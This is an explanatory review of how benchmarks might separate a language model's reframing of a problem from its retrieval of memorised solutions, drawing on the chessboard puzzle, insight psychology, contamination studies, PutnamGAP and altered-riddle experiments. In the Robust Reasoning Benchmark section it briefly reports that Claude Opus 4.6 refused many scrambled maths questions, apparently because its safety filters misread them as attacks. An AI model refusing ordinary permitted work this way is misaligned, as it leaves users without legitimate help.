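# Can evaluations tell whether a language model has reframed a problem or retrieved a memorised result?

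## What reframing and retrieval mean, and why a correct answer does not separate them

Developers measure large language models mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark score counts correct answers but does not show how the model reached them. *Reframing* means solving a problem by representing it differently, which makes new steps possible. *Retrieval* means producing an answer, a proof or a method that the solver already met in training or looked up during the test. Knowing which of these produced a score helps predict how the model will do on other problems, because good retrieval helps much less when nobody has already solved the problem or a close relative of it.

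*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) argues that accuracy on final answers gives little insight into how a model reached any particular answer. A puzzle about dominoes shows why.

### The chessboard with two corners missing

In a puzzle that the philosopher Max Black published in 1946, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, leaving 62 squares. The task is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the board. Someone who tries one arrangement after another will keep failing without learning whether a different one would work. The usual short proof uses the colours of the squares. Each domino covers one dark square and one light one, so 31 dominoes would cover 31 of each. But the two missing corners have the same colour, so the cut board has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes cannot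 cover it.

The question never mentioned colour. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, proposed the puzzle in 1964 as a hard case for theorem-proving programs, because a straightforward statement of it in logic cannot express the colours. In *Creative Solutions to Problems* (1999), he used it to define a creative solution as one that uses concepts found in neither the statement of the problem nor the general knowledge around it.

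A person who spots the point about colours will answer "no", and so will a person who read the puzzle years ago and remembers only that it can't be done. A computer can also reach that answer without doing either. McCarthy describes a program by Mark Stickel that took 80.3 seconds to show that no covering exists. It worked on a formula with 256 yes-or-no variables, one for each square and each direction in which a domino might stick out of it. McCarthy called this kind of proof genuinely non-creative.

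Asking for a proof as well as an answer helps only a little, since people who have read the puzzle have usually read the proof too. Even an unusual proof is weak evidence of how someone arrived at it. Shmuel Winograd of IBM found a proof that doesn't use colours. In any covering, an odd number of dominoes would have to project from the top row into the second, an odd number from the second into the third, and so on down the board. The sum of these seven odd numbers is the number of vertical dominoes, which is therefore odd. The same argument run sideways gives an odd number of horizontal dominoes, so the total is even, but covering the board takes 31. According to McCarthy, Winograd got the opening step from a film about teaching in which a student began the argument and the teacher cut him off, but a reader could not learn this from the proof.

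### Restructuring in the psychology of insight

The idea of reframing comes from psychologists who study insight, some of whom used this puzzle. *Does Meta-space Theory Explain Insight?* (Wolf, Beskin and Dietrich, 1995) summarises work from 1990 by Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon, who started from the older view of problem solving as search through a *problem space*. A problem space consists of starting states, operations that turn one state into another, and goal states. Laying dominoes on the cut board is a search through one such space, and it cannot succeed. Kaplan and Simon added a second search, through the possible problem spaces, in which a solver who is making no progress gives up the current representation and looks for another. In their experiments, the fast solvers were those who noticed early that a domino always covers two different colours while the missing squares share one.

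Ohlsson (1990), in *The Mechanism of Restructuring in Geometry*, described the change in more detail. Three students learned some theorems of plane geometry and then thought aloud while they worked on proofs. One wanted to show that two lines had equal length. He saw them as two sides of one triangle, tried to prove that triangle isosceles, and got stuck. Then he saw the same lines as matching sides of two other triangles, which he had already proved congruent, and he finished quickly. The drawing was the same, but he had re-encoded the lines, so a theorem he already knew but had been unable to use now applied.

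Ohlsson found only ten such events in about nine hours of work. In two of the three cases he analysed in detail, the student came to see the figure differently and still failed. Reframing therefore doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and a solver can also get the answer right without it.

When the first representation is a bad one, the cause is usually past experience. *Constraint Relaxation and Chunk Decomposition in Insight Problem Solving* (Knoblich, Ohlsson and colleagues, 1999) tested this with false equations in Roman numerals, built from matchsticks, which the solver has to make true by moving a single stick. IV = III + III is fairly easy, because the stick in front of the V can go behind it to make VI. III = III + III is harder, because the solver has to turn the upright stick of the plus sign to get III = III = III, and school arithmetic teaches that operators are fixed and that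 equations are for calculating something. Solvers must drop constraints of this kind (*constraint relaxation*) or break a familiar symbol into its sticks (*chunk decomposition*). Knoblich and colleagues also predicted that the change would last, so that a solver who had once seen a plus sign as two separate sticks would find the next such problem easy.

In *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving*, Nasvytis and Fan (2026) found a pattern that fits this in 189 people who each attempted five matchstick problems. After a first success, people whose later problems needed the same trick solved 83.7% of them, and in half the time. The trick they had found by insight on the second problem was a method they could reuse by the fourth. People whose later problems each needed a different trick solved 44.0%.

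This matters a good deal for language models because their training text contains a great many of other people's first successes. Knowledge can also make the switch unnecessary for humans. According to *Surprise! Why Insightful Solution Is Pleasurable*, a review of research on the "aha" experience, chess players solve the chessboard puzzle faster than other people do but report less surprise and fewer sudden solutions. Presumably they are more likely to consider the colours from the start.

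Only the functional part of the theory carries over to machines, namely that changing a representation makes different steps available. A model need not get stuck or feel surprise. Even the functional part calls for some caution, because Wolf and colleagues object that Kaplan and Simon's theory is unfalsifiable. An observer can afterwards redescribe whatever a solver did as a move to a better problem space. Similarly, anyone who sees only a model's finished proof can always describe it as the result of reframing.

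### Between recall and a new representation

Reframing and retrieval are the ends of a range. *Verbatim recall* is the simplest form of retrieval, where the solver repeats "no" or copies out the published proof. *Recall of a method* falls in between. The solver knows that colouring settles domino puzzles like this one, and so can solve the puzzle for a ten-by-ten board, or for a board missing any two squares of the same colour, without having seen either before. A *new representation* is at the reframing end, as when someone who has never seen a colouring argument thinks of counting colours.

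The difficult case is *reapplication*, which means using a known theorem or technique on a problem to which the solver has never seen anyone apply it. Suppose a solver knows the colouring argument only from dominoes, and is asked whether a knight can start in one corner of a full chessboard, visit every square exactly once and finish in the opposite corner. Each move takes the knight to a square of the other colour. The tour takes 63 moves, an odd number, so it must end on a different colour from the one it started on. But opposite corners have the same colour, so the tour is impossible.

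This solver arguably reframed the problem. The question mentions no colours, and the solver had to turn a path into an alternating sequence before the old trick could apply, which is close to what Ohlsson's student did with his two lines. But one can also say that the solver already knew the idea and only noticed that two chessboard puzzles were alike. The psychological theory does not settle which description is right, because every solution uses some old knowledge, and on Knoblich and colleagues' account a new representation works by activating knowledge that had been dormant.

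It seems more useful to ask how far the wording of a problem points to the technique. A solver who searches memory will find the theorem if the problem mentions the objects the theorem is about, but when the problem must first be translated into other objects, remembering the theorem does not supply the translation. This is a matter of degree, and competent judges can disagree about where a given proof falls.

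Novelty also has two senses. A solution is *new to the model* if nothing the model has seen contains it, and *new to the literature* if nobody has published it. If a model that had never seen a colouring argument came up with one, the argument would be new to the model but not to the literature, since it would come some eighty years after Black. Running Stickel's program on a lopsided board that nobody has examined would produce a result new to the literature without any change of representation. McCarthy's definition concerns neither kind of novelty, because he set out to judge the solution rather than the solver. By his standard, the colouring proof is still creative when a schoolchild copies it out.

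To decide whether a model reframed a problem, we need to know whether the result was new to the model. That is harder to check than whether it was new to the literature. Anyone can search the literature, but few people outside a company can search the data its models trained on.

### Contamination by copies and contamination by practice

*Contamination* is the presence of test questions, their answers or close copies in a model's training data. Researchers also use the word for extensive training on the same kind of task. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), an early large-scale comparison of models, counted a model as contaminated if it had trained on data of the same kind as the test, even if its developers had done this deliberately. Li and Flanigan named this broader form in *Task Contamination* (2023) and looked for it by prompting models to write out training examples.

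Nwadike and colleagues compare two hypothetical models, one that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type and one that has seen 10,000. Answering a fourth question may still require some reasoning, while answering a 10,001st may require little more than what they call "muscle memory". Neither model has seen the new question before, so a search of the training data for copies would find none in either case.

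The two forms can also overlap, as Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) show in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*. They searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that either had the same content as a test question in different words or supplied the insight the question required. They found at least one such item for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for about 76% of a set of contest problems from the website CodeForces. These figures are lower bounds, because the search covered all of the later training data but only a 1% sample of the initial text. The best single filter that developers normally use to clean training data removed only 6.5% of the duplicates.

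Then they trained the model on reworded duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a set of reasoning questions about short stories. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half, and by about as much on the other half, for which the model had seen no duplicates. Training on text that only resembled the questions in topic had almost no effect. When they mixed in duplicates at the rate they estimated for real training data, four items in 10,000, accuracy on the unseen questions still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy did not rise on a related set of detective puzzles, but this comparison is weak because the model started close to chance there.

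Training on copies of some benchmark questions can also improve a model's answers to the others. Removing the copied questions may therefore still leave an inflated score on the rest.

### What would count as evidence

Wolf and colleagues insist that an experiment supports a theory only if its outcome could have counted against the theory, and only if a rival theory predicts something else. The *likelihood ratio* puts a number on this. It is the probability of a test result if the model reframed, divided by the probability of the same result if the model retrieved. To update, one multiplies the odds held before the test by the ratio:

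odds after = odds before × P(result if reframing) ÷ P(result if retrieval)

The figures below are invented, and each row starts from even odds.

| Result of the test | Probability if the model reframed | Probability if it retrieved | Ratio | Chance of reframing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to a well-known problem | 90% | 90% | 1 | 50% |
| Correct answer to an item that memory handles badly | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% |
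| The same item, after a close copy has leaked into training | 80% | 60% | 1.3 | 57% |
| The original item, with a grader who passes 30% of wrong answers | 86% | 44% | 2.0 | 66% |

In the first row, the model did very well, but the tester learned nothing about how it reached its answer. The leaked copy in the third row doesn't change the model's ability to reframe, but it ruins the test by making retrieval more likely to succeed. A lenient grader does similar damage. Neither problem shows up in the score.

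The result also depends on the starting odds. Someone who first gave reframing a 10% chance would raise that to only about 31% after a success with a likelihood ratio of 4. More items help if they are independent. Two successes at 4 to 1 combine to give 16 to 1, which raises a starting chance of 50% to 94%. But if both items come from one web page that the model has read, retrieval that succeeds on one will tend to succeed on the other, so the second success adds very little.

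Choosing problems on which people need insight does not guarantee a high ratio, because a model that has read a problem may not need to restructure it. Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Metacognitive Bottleneck*, used Japanese children's riddles, most of which depend on a pun or on taking a written character apart. People solved 52.9% of them on average. Among models released between 2023 and 2025, those built to reason at length averaged 17.6% and the others 7.6%. Mizumoto and colleagues take the low scores as a sign that the models had not memorised riddles of this type, which is reasonable for the low scorers. The same reasoning does not apply to GPT-5, the newest model they tested, whose score fell within the margin of error of the human average. GPT-5 may have retrieved its answers, since the riddles came from a public website with the answers one click away. Mizumoto and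 colleagues propose keeping some riddles private and writing new ones after a model's training has ended, which would make it less likely that a model could answer from memory.

### Two kinds of variant

The other way to lower the chance that memory succeeds is to alter a known problem. A *solution-preserving variant* is a changed version that the original method still solves. The tester may reword the problem, rename its parts or swap its numbers. If the model relies on verbatim recall, its accuracy should fall as the variants differ more from the memorised text. If it remembers the method or reframes the problem, its accuracy should hold up. A drop therefore suggests verbatim recall, while steady accuracy rules that out but doesn't show whether the model remembered the method or reframed the problem. Rewording the chessboard puzzle leaves its answer as "no", so a model that recognises the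 puzzle can still pass from memory alone. Numerical problems work better because new numbers make the old answer wrong.

A *solution-changing variant* looks like the original problem, but the original answer or method is wrong for it. For example, if we remove one dark square and one light square instead of two opposite corners, 31 dominoes can always cover the rest of the board. The proof uses a closed loop that passes through all 64 squares, moving from neighbour to neighbour. Removing one square of each colour cuts the loop into stretches with an even number of squares, which dominoes can cover end to end. A model that retrieves the original result would confidently answer "no", perhaps with the colouring proof. A solver who understands that proof will notice that the colours now balance and will have to look for another argument. But the result for this variant is also a published theorem,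 so a model may have memorised it too.

Such variants mislead people too. *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes a classic experiment in which participants solved five problems about measuring water with jugs, all with the same method, and then got a similar-looking problem that needed a different method. Many declared it insoluble, although a control group without the practice solved it easily. A failure of this kind therefore suggests that the solver relied on memory on that occasion, but it doesn't show that the solver was unable to work out the answer.

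*MATH-Perturb* (2025) applied both kinds of change to 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a widely used collection of competition questions, using the simple changes as a control for the hard ones. Every model tested, all from early 2025 or earlier, lost accuracy on the hard changes. That loss alone could mean that the new problems were more difficult, so the errors are better evidence. Many came from a model applying a technique it had learned in training without checking whether it still fitted, and showing the model the original problem and its solution could make this worse.

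Solution-changing variants can fail less obviously when the method stops working but the answer stays the same. Suppose we start with a full chessboard and remove the two neighbours of one corner square, which share a colour, and any two squares of the other colour except the corner itself. This leaves 30 squares of each colour, so the counting argument no longer shows that dominoes can't cover the board. Covering it is still impossible, because the corner square has no neighbour left to share a domino with. A model that repeats the remembered "no" is right about this board, and only someone who reads its proof will see that the reason is wrong.

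## PutnamGAP: competition problems in new wording

The William Lowell Putnam Competition is an annual mathematics contest for undergraduates in North America. Its problems suit a test for retrieval because many need an idea rather than a routine calculation, and models' training data probably includes many of the solutions. In *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning*, Hao, Zhai and Wan (2025) built the PutnamGAP collection by taking all 1,051 problems set between 1938 and 2024 and making five variants of each that the original method should still solve.

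### Earlier tests that changed the numbers

Srivastava and colleagues started this line of work in *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap* (2024). They rewrote part of MATH, the collection that *MATH-Perturb* later altered, as code that generates new numbers and the matching answers. The leading models of the time lost between 58% and 80% of their accuracy on these new versions, although Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompts to narrow the gap.

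*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda et al., 2025) applied the idea to Putnam problems. In an early draft with 52 altered problems, OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview lost about 30% of its accuracy. The published version altered 100 problems, and o1-preview's drop was 19.6 percentage points according to the abstract but 17% according to the results section. Only the names and phrasing changed in 63 of the 100 problems, while the numbers changed too in the other 37. A single figure therefore combined the results of two quite different tests, which PutnamGAP separates.

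### One problem and its variants

Four of the five variants change only the names of the variables and the given quantities. OpenAI's model o3 proposes the new names, which may be helpful, unrelated, misleading or random, and a program rejects any name that clashes with another. The fifth, the *kernel variant*, changes the setting and the answer but should keep the plan of the proof.

Hao and colleagues illustrate this with a problem from 1938. A buoy consists of a cylinder and two equal cones, each as tall as the cylinder. Which shape has the greatest volume for a given surface area?

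| Version | Radius | Height | Volume | Best ratio of height to radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | r | h | V | 2/√5, about 0.894 |
| Helpful names | radius | altitude | volume | the same |
| Unrelated words | monument | daybreak | calendar | the same |
| Misleading terms | perimeterlength | depthvalue | surfacearea | the same |
| Random letters | qzxwvtnp | yrklsfhd | mnbvcxza | the same |
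| Kernel variant | r | h | V | about 1.552 |

In the kernel variant, the float has a single cone, half as tall as the cylinder, and its flat bottom counts towards the surface area. The solver still writes the area and the volume in terms of r and h, uses the fixed area to eliminate one variable, differentiates, and checks the ends of the range.

The plan is the same, but the algebra is harder. If k is the height divided by the radius, the original reduces to 2√(1 + k²) = 3k, which gives k² = 4/5. The variant leads to 15k³ − 32k² + 96k − 128 = 0, which has no neat solution. A model could remember the 1938 solution perfectly, follow its steps, and still make a mistake in the longer calculation.

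The 1938 buoy question also shows a weakness in the renaming. It contains no symbols, so its four renamed versions are identical to the original. The new names appear only in the reference solution, which the model isn't given. If a model gets the original right and a renamed version wrong, the difference is due to chance. Each such problem dilutes the measured effect of renaming.

### How far the checks can be trusted

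Kernel variants need checking because a model, o3, wrote them, whereas renaming can't change the mathematics. The model broke each official solution into steps, described the steps in general terms, substituted a new object, and worked forward to a new solution and a new question. Five separate runs of o3 judged whether the result was sound and followed the plan of the official solution. A variant passed when all five approved it in two consecutive rounds, and o3 repaired the ones that failed. Of the 1,051 candidates, 987 passed without repair and the other 64 passed after being repaired. A manual audit of a tenth of the variants found no substantive errors.

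Hao and colleagues put the chance of a flawed variant being accepted at less than one in ten billion. This estimate depends on five runs of the same model making independent mistakes, which is unlikely. They also estimate the judges' error rate from 25 rejected candidates, a sample that can show how often the judges reject good variants but not how often they accept bad ones.

The paper describes in detail four cases where o3 solved the original problem but failed the kernel variant, and all four are poor comparisons. In one, the original defines u, v and w as infinite series in x, and the task is to prove that u³ + v³ + w³ − 3uvw always equals 1. The variant raises the first term of u from 1 to 2, and the task becomes proving that the expression always equals 8. That can't be proved, because it is false. The expression equals 8 when x is 0 but about 8.008 when x is 1.

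In another variant, the solver must find the length of "the segment" between two points on a curve. o3 gave the straight-line distance, which is a natural reading, but the expected answer was the length along the curve. A third variant refers to the hyperplane (a plane in higher dimensions) that passes through a given point and is perpendicular to another hyperplane, although in three or more dimensions there are infinitely many. In the fourth case, the original problem offered a choice between a question about determinants and one about a quadratic. o3 answered the quadratic question in the original, but the variant was about determinants.

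These four problems, all from 1938 and 1939, can't establish an error rate for the whole collection, but they suggest that the judges and the audit missed some serious faults. Each such fault makes the models look more dependent on the original wording than they are.

Language models also did the grading, comparing each answer with a reference solution. For the 803 problems that ask for a proof, they were told to fail any answer with even a small gap or error. For the 248 calculations, the final answer mattered most. Graders from three companies agreed on at least 49 of 50 sample solutions, and a human check of a tenth of the grades put their precision and recall above 97%. The grading therefore looks consistent, but that does not correct for errors in the questions themselves.

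### The scores

Each of 18 models attempted every item once. The table gives accuracy on the original problems and the change, in percentage points, for each kind of variant. It covers eight of these models, plus DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a newer model that Hao and colleagues ran on a sample of 100 problems.

| Model | Original | Helpful names | Unrelated words | Misleading terms | Random letters | Kernel variant |
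|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.4% | −3.1 | −4.1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | −14.9 |
| Grok 4 | 60.1% | −1.1 | −3.4 | −4.2 | −4.9 | −14.6 |
| o3 | 51.5% | +1.3 | −3.8 | −2.0 | −4.7 | −12.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42.8% | −0.2 | −3.8 | −1.9 | −5.2 | −15.2 |
| o4-mini | 41.5% | +1.5 | −3.2 | −3.0 | −1.1 | −12.4 |
| Kimi K2 | 27.2% | −1.4 | −3.5 | −3.4 | −3.8 | −14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 26.5% | −3.5 | −4.3 | −4.8 | −5.1 | −12.7 |
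| GPT-4o | 6.5% | −0.1 | −1.1 | −1.8 | −1.8 | −3.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (sample) | 57–59% | −3.5 | −4.7 | −8.0 | −11.8 | −23.7 |

Renaming lowered the 18 models' scores only slightly, by at most 5.6 points. Kernel variants reduced the stronger models' scores by 12 to 15 points. The weakest models lost only two or three points, but they had few correct answers to begin with.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's drop on kernel variants is larger than that of any of the 18 models, but it was measured on only 76 problems because some runs returned no usable answer. The model solved the original and failed the variant on 24 of these problems, and did the reverse on six. Better models may still have trouble with kernel variants, but the sample is too small to show whether the gap is growing.

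### Chance, difficulty and memory

Hao and colleagues put more weight on a different measure, the share of problems a model solved in the original form and then missed in the variant. This measure makes the losses look much bigger: across all models, it is 57% for kernel variants and 30% even for helpful names. But helpful names lowered average accuracy by less than one point, so the models must have gained nearly as many problems as they lost. Most of that 30% is therefore chance variation between attempts. When Hao and colleagues gave four models another try, without help, at renamed problems they had missed, the models solved about a quarter of them.

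Chance alone does not explain the drop on kernel variants. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a sister model of V4-Pro, answered 87 original problems and their kernel variants three times, and its accuracy was 20 to 26 percentage points lower on the variants each time.

Much of that drop probably comes from harder mathematics. In a separate check, DeepSeek-V4-Flash compared every original with its kernel variant, without knowing which was which or how any model had done. It rated 487 of the variants harder, 27 easier and 537 about the same. On those 537 pairs, the average accuracy of the 18 models fell by 3.4 points, from 21.5% to 18.1%, compared with about ten points over the whole collection. The originals in these pairs were harder to begin with, so the models had fewer correct answers to lose, but the relative loss was also less than half as large, at 16% of the correct answers instead of about 35%.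 On the same problems, the most damaging kind of renaming lowered accuracy by 2.0 points.

A model's estimate of difficulty is only a rough guide, so Hao and colleagues also looked at the 333 pairs in which neither the statement nor the solution had changed much in length. The loss on these pairs was 5.6 points, compared with at most 3.1 for renaming. Some gap remains after both controls, but it is much smaller than the headline figures.

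*MathAdv* (2026) gives some support for a real effect of this kind. Experts reworded its theorem-proving problems by hand, both in ordinary language and in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Most models solved the original but failed the rewording more often than the reverse, although the numbers were small. The experts may have avoided some of the faults in PutnamGAP's kernel variants, but a reworded problem can still be harder than the original.

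Even a real gap need not come from lost memory. If it did, it should be widest for the problems that models are most likely to have read. *Putnam-AXIOM* had already put 518 of the problems online as clean text, while Hao and colleagues argue that most of the older archive existed only as scanned books, which limits how much of it models could have trained on. The loss on kernel variants was 12.1 points for the 518 and 7.7 points for the other 533, which fits the memory explanation. However, Gulati and colleagues had picked the 518 for having a single answer that a program could check, and models may have lost more on these because they had solved more of the originals. And if models hadn't read the other 533, something besides memory must have caused the 7.7-point loss.

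Two further experiments tested ways to repair the failures. One used 100 problems whose variable names had been replaced with random letters. A hint to restore ordinary symbols raised o3's score from 48% to 58%, though the rise could be due to chance. If it is real, the reason may be that strange names make the algebra more laborious, or that ordinary symbols help the model recognise a problem from its training data.

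In the other experiment, four models received the opening of a correct solution to a variant they had failed, which ought to help a model that has lost track of the plan. The share of renamed problems they solved rose from about 25% to between 35% and 44%, depending on the kind of name, and the share of kernel variants rose from 16% to 23%. Hao and colleagues conclude that failures on kernel variants are different in kind and harder to fix. But the opening changed the outcome for only 21 kernel variants, 15 of them for the better, so the experiment was too small to show much either way.

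### Disturbing only the text

When a model fails after the numbers in a problem change, it is hard to tell whether its reasoning or its arithmetic went wrong. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoid this problem by keeping the numbers, logic and answer the same. They took the 2024 and 2025 questions of the AIME, an American school competition, and altered the text in 13 ways. Some alterations are mild, such as putting "not not" in front of numbers and adjectives, or swapping words for their opposites and supplying a glossary. Others reverse the letters of every word, mix two problems letter by letter, or write the question into a grid along a winding path. Wherever the text needs decoding, the prompt includes the rule and an instruction to recover the original question before solving it.

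The newest models Golikov and colleagues tested were GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 lost 3% on average and Gemini 8%. Claude lost 52%, but mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the scrambled text as an attack. Among the open-weight models, Qwen3-30B lost 47% and Nemotron-7B 53%.

The 50% drop seems to come more from the difficulty of decoding the text than from memorised wording. When the 2024 questions ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, Gemini scored 99% and Qwen3 16%. When the same text ran up and down the columns, Gemini scored 65% and Qwen3 about 1%. The direction of the text doesn't change what either model remembers about the problem, but it can make decoding harder, because language models read text in chunks of several letters and running the text along columns breaks those chunks apart.

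Length itself also causes errors. Nemotron-7B wrote an average of 27,000 tokens (the chunks in which models read and write) on questions laid out around the edge of a rectangle, and got none of them right. The limit was 32,000 tokens, and an answer that reached it counted as wrong. Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary, unscrambled problems in a row and scored only the last. Every model with public weights did worse on that problem than when it was given alone.

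Altering the text therefore lowers the scores of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro only slightly on average. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score fell much more, by 24 points, on PutnamGAP's kernel variants, but those variants change the mathematics as well as the wording.

### What a steady score rules out

A small drop is also weaker evidence against retrieval than it looks, because a model that correctly decodes the text in the *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* has recovered the original question and can give the answer if it memorised it. GPT-5.4's steady score shows that it can decode scrambled text, but not whether it had seen the AIME problems before.

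PutnamGAP's renamed problems are a slightly stricter test because they never fully return to the familiar wording. If a model's score doesn't drop on them, that is evidence against recall that depends on the exact symbols. But a model that recognises the problem can still pass, as with the reworded chessboard puzzle.

When only the numbers in a problem change, a model can still solve it almost entirely with a remembered method. One problem in *Putnam-AXIOM* asks how many points of a grid, with coordinates from 0 to 2011, cannot be the end of a certain kind of spiral. The answer is 10,053. The variant replaces 2011 with 4680, and the answer becomes 23,398. The published solution adds up five rows and columns of excluded points, which comes to 5n − 2 when the largest coordinate is n. A model that has read this solution can answer the variant by calculating 5 × 4680 − 2.

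Gulati and colleagues measured how much this kind of exposure helps by deliberately contaminating a model through further training. Its accuracy rose from 23% to 80% on the original problems and from 12% to 33% on the variants. They stress the wider gap between the two, which suggests that the model had memorised the originals. But its score on the variants also nearly tripled. Some of that gain is recall of answers, since most of the variants changed only names and phrasing and kept the old answer, and some may be recall of methods. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar spillover from copied questions to new ones.

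Kernel variants also have this problem, because they are designed to keep the original plan of proof. A model that has memorised the plan should pass if it can handle the new algebra, and so should a model that works out the plan itself. The likelihood ratio between reframing and recall of a method is therefore close to 1, however well the model does. A higher ratio would require a variant on which the memorised method fails, or one that removes the familiar names from a whole domain so that the model has nothing to recognise.

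## Riddles and mathematics problems changed so that the remembered solution fails

Well-known riddles suit this kind of test because the internet is full of them and their answers, and changing a few words can remove the trick. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) collected 30 riddles and wrote an altered version of each that still looks like a riddle and keeps most of the wording, but has a straightforward answer.

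In one of the original riddles, two fathers and two sons catch three fish and have one each. This works because they are only three people: a grandfather, his son and his grandson. In the altered version they catch four fish, so four people can have one each and there is no puzzle. A model that still answers "grandfather, father and son" accounts for only three of the four fish.

### Nine models and a hundred people

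Nine models answered all 60 items ten times each, in separate sessions, giving one answer and a one-sentence explanation each time. Fascendini and colleagues report that none of the models used an extended thinking mode. Of the 5,400 responses, 87 were blank or followed no clear strategy, leaving 5,313 for analysis.

Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answer and the strategy separately. It marked a strategy as *inventive* if the explanation relied on a trick or an unusual reading, and as *literal* if the explanation took the question at face value. A person independently scored 240 of the responses and mostly gave the same scores.

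The second score, for strategy, matters because a remembered answer is sometimes still marked correct. In another riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible if Sunday is his horse's name. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday. A model that still mentions the horse's name hasn't contradicted anything, and its answer counts as correct under the more permissive of the study's two answer keys. Only the strategy score shows that the model still treated the riddle as a trick question. The figures below use the permissive key, but the strict one gives the same overall pattern.

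The models answered 84.9% of the genuine riddles correctly and 50.7% of the altered ones. In the regression, the difference is 2.37 in log-odds, so the odds of a correct answer were about 10.7 times as high (e^2.37) for the genuine riddles. The percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 5.5, but they pool riddles of very different difficulty and models of very different ability, which the regression takes into account.

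A hundred adults, given six items each, showed the opposite pattern, getting 50.5% of the genuine riddles right and 80.5% of the altered ones. They used inventive reasoning on 11.6% of the altered items, compared with 49.7% for the models. When the models got an altered item wrong, their reasoning was inventive 90.8% of the time.

Fascendini and colleagues also tested memory directly by giving each model the first 40% of every genuine riddle and telling it to continue word for word. The table shows how many riddles each model completed almost exactly, alongside its other results. The last column is a regression estimate.

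| Model | Riddles recalled | Correct, genuine | Correct, altered | Inventive reasoning, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% | 3.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% | 63.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% | 63.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% | 37.3% |
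| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% | 36.0% |

A one-standard-deviation increase in how well a model recalled a particular riddle raised its odds of solving the original by 43% and lowered its odds of solving the altered version by 24%. General ability can't easily explain this, because a more able model should do better on both.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is the exception. It recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but switched to literal reasoning on nearly all the altered items, so a model can memorise a riddle without being misled by it. The study doesn't explain why Gemini differed. Researchers have been publishing altered puzzles since at least 2024, so Google may have trained it on questions like these, but that is a guess.

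### Why the remembered wrong answer is evidence

When a model fails one of PutnamGAP's kernel variants, the cause could be that a memorised solution no longer works, that the algebra is harder or that the question is faulty. A wrong answer to an altered riddle can be more informative, because a model that is retrieving should give the original riddle's answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model relying on memory repeats the old answer 60% of the time, while a model working from the new text gives it 3% of the time. A single repeat of the old answer would then favour retrieval by 20 to 1.

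The ratio is much lower for a yes-or-no question, where any mistake matches the old answer. It also depends on checking that the wrong answer is the old one. The strategy score in *The Riddle Riddle* doesn't include this check, because a model that makes up a new trick also counts as inventive.

In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) made small edits to 97 well-known puzzles so that the answers became obvious. People then read the models' solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 93.8% of the originals but only 62.9% of the easy versions. Of its 36 wrong answers to the easy versions, 20 reproduced the original solution almost exactly and another 10 contained pieces of it.

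Some correct answers also relied on memory. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and whenever two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to decide whether they can all become the same colour. They can't, and the usual proof uses remainders after division by three. Malek and colleagues changed the 13 to 15, so that every purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all of them turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 used the remainders again, found that they no longer ruled out a single colour, and answered "yes". The answer is right, but o1 didn't prove it, because the remainders can allow a single colour without showing that the chameleons can reach it.

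To find out whether the models couldn't handle the easy versions, Malek and colleagues moved 64 of them to new settings without changing the logic, for example by replacing chameleons with football fans. Every model did better. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 55% to 66% and o1 from 50% to 59%, while o3 gained only five points, or about three puzzles. Models wrote the first drafts of the new versions, so some of the gain could come from clearer wording, but the improvement across all the models suggests that the familiar text itself was causing errors.

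### Mathematics problems with a broken method

*MATH-Perturb* applies the same idea to competition mathematics. Twelve PhD students with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two versions of each problem, a simple one that the original method should still solve and a hard one that it should not. Both versions have a different answer from the original, so a memorised answer is always wrong. The last column of the table gives the number of wrong answers to hard versions that matched the original answer.

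| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change | Errors repeating the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

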